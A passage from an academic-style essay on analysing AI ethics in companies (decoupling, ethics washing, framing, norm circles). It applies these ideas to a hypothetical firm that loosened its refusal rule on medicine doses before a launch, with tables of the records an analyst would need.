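Other researchers study decoupling, the gap between formal policy and daily work that Meyer and Rowan described. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) treats a company's failure to turn its principles into regular practice as the mark of "ethics washing". Decoupling is easier to check for than an institutional logic, because the analyst can compare a written policy with what staff did without judging anyone's sincerity. But staff can follow a policy faithfully without achieving its purpose, a problem that *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) considers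 likely in AI ethics.

The gap between a company's stated values and its decisions can also close. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes how employees use their discretion to turn symbolic commitments into real ones. A value that a company adopted for publicity might therefore guide its decisions two years later, and an analyst's earlier verdict of "hijacked" would be out of date.

Two further alternatives focus on people. *Are logics enough?* recommends studying framing, or how people present an issue to one another in everyday work. Staff who call refusals "friction" will probably handle them differently from staff who call them "protection". *Institutional Logics Versus Norm Circles* (Modell, 2026) compares logics with norm circles, groups of people who endorse and enforce a norm. An analyst using norm circles would ask who at the company would have praised the head of product for loosening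 the rule and who would have objected. This would give a regulator names, which are more useful than the label "market logic".

### The refusal rule

An analyst could apply the first two components to the company that loosened its rule on medicine doses three weeks before a launch. Suppose its announcement says that pharmacists consider standard doses basic information. An analyst who saw only the public documents would reach a different conclusion from one who also had the e-mails and minutes.

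| What the analyst compares | Public documents | E-mails and minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Pharmacists' views; test results | The launch date; the largest customer's complaint |
| Authority | "We" | The head of product, over the head of safety's objection |
| Attention | Patients' needs | A rival's launch in the same week |
| Likely logic | Profession | Market and corporation |

To relate the logics, the analyst would first check whether a law had dictated the rule, which would make the lack of medical input uninformative. No law did so here, so the analyst would apply the three indicators to the professional logic. The analyst would assess durability by asking whether medical advice had influenced the company's rules before the customer complained, and integration by asking whether the advisers could block a change or set a limit on unsafe answers. The third indicator is conflicts.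 The head of safety lost the argument, and the analyst would need to know whether the company had followed a procedure or the head of product had simply prevailed.

If the pharmacists' views appear nowhere in the records until the announcement, "hijacked" is the more likely classification. It would still be an inference, since the head of product may have sincerely believed the change was good for patients as well as for sales.

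In the other version of the example, the company faced no rival or complaint, and its medical advisers had argued for the change for a year. Their memos would support durability, and "hybrid" would be the better classification if their advice had settled the matter. An analyst with only the public documents would classify both decisions the same way and be wrong about at least one.

To tell the two versions apart, the analyst would need these records:

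| Record | What the analyst could learn |
|---|---|
| Dated drafts of the rule and of the annotators' guidelines | Whether the change began before or after the complaint |
| The customer's complaint and the company's reply | What the customer asked for and whether the company promised it |
| Minutes and e-mails from the weeks before the launch | Who decided, who objected, and which alternatives they discussed |
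| Several years of memos from the medical advisers | Whether their advice mattered when no customer was complaining |
| The test results and any limit set before the test | Whether 4 unsafe answers out of 50 met an existing standard |
| The release procedure and earlier safety objections | How the company usually settles such conflicts |
| Other changes the advisers requested, and the outcomes | Whether the company follows medical advice that brings no commercial benefit |

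The last record could be the most informative. Suppose the advisers requested ten changes, and large customers also wanted five of them. If the company made four of those five changes but only one of the other five, the analyst would have good reason to think customers' wishes mattered more than medical advice. But the customers might have happened to support the better proposals, so the analyst would also have to compare the medical case for each.

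The company holds nearly all of these records. A court or a regulator with the right powers could demand them, but most analysts would have to ask the company for them. Staff who expected outsiders to read their minutes might also write them more carefully.
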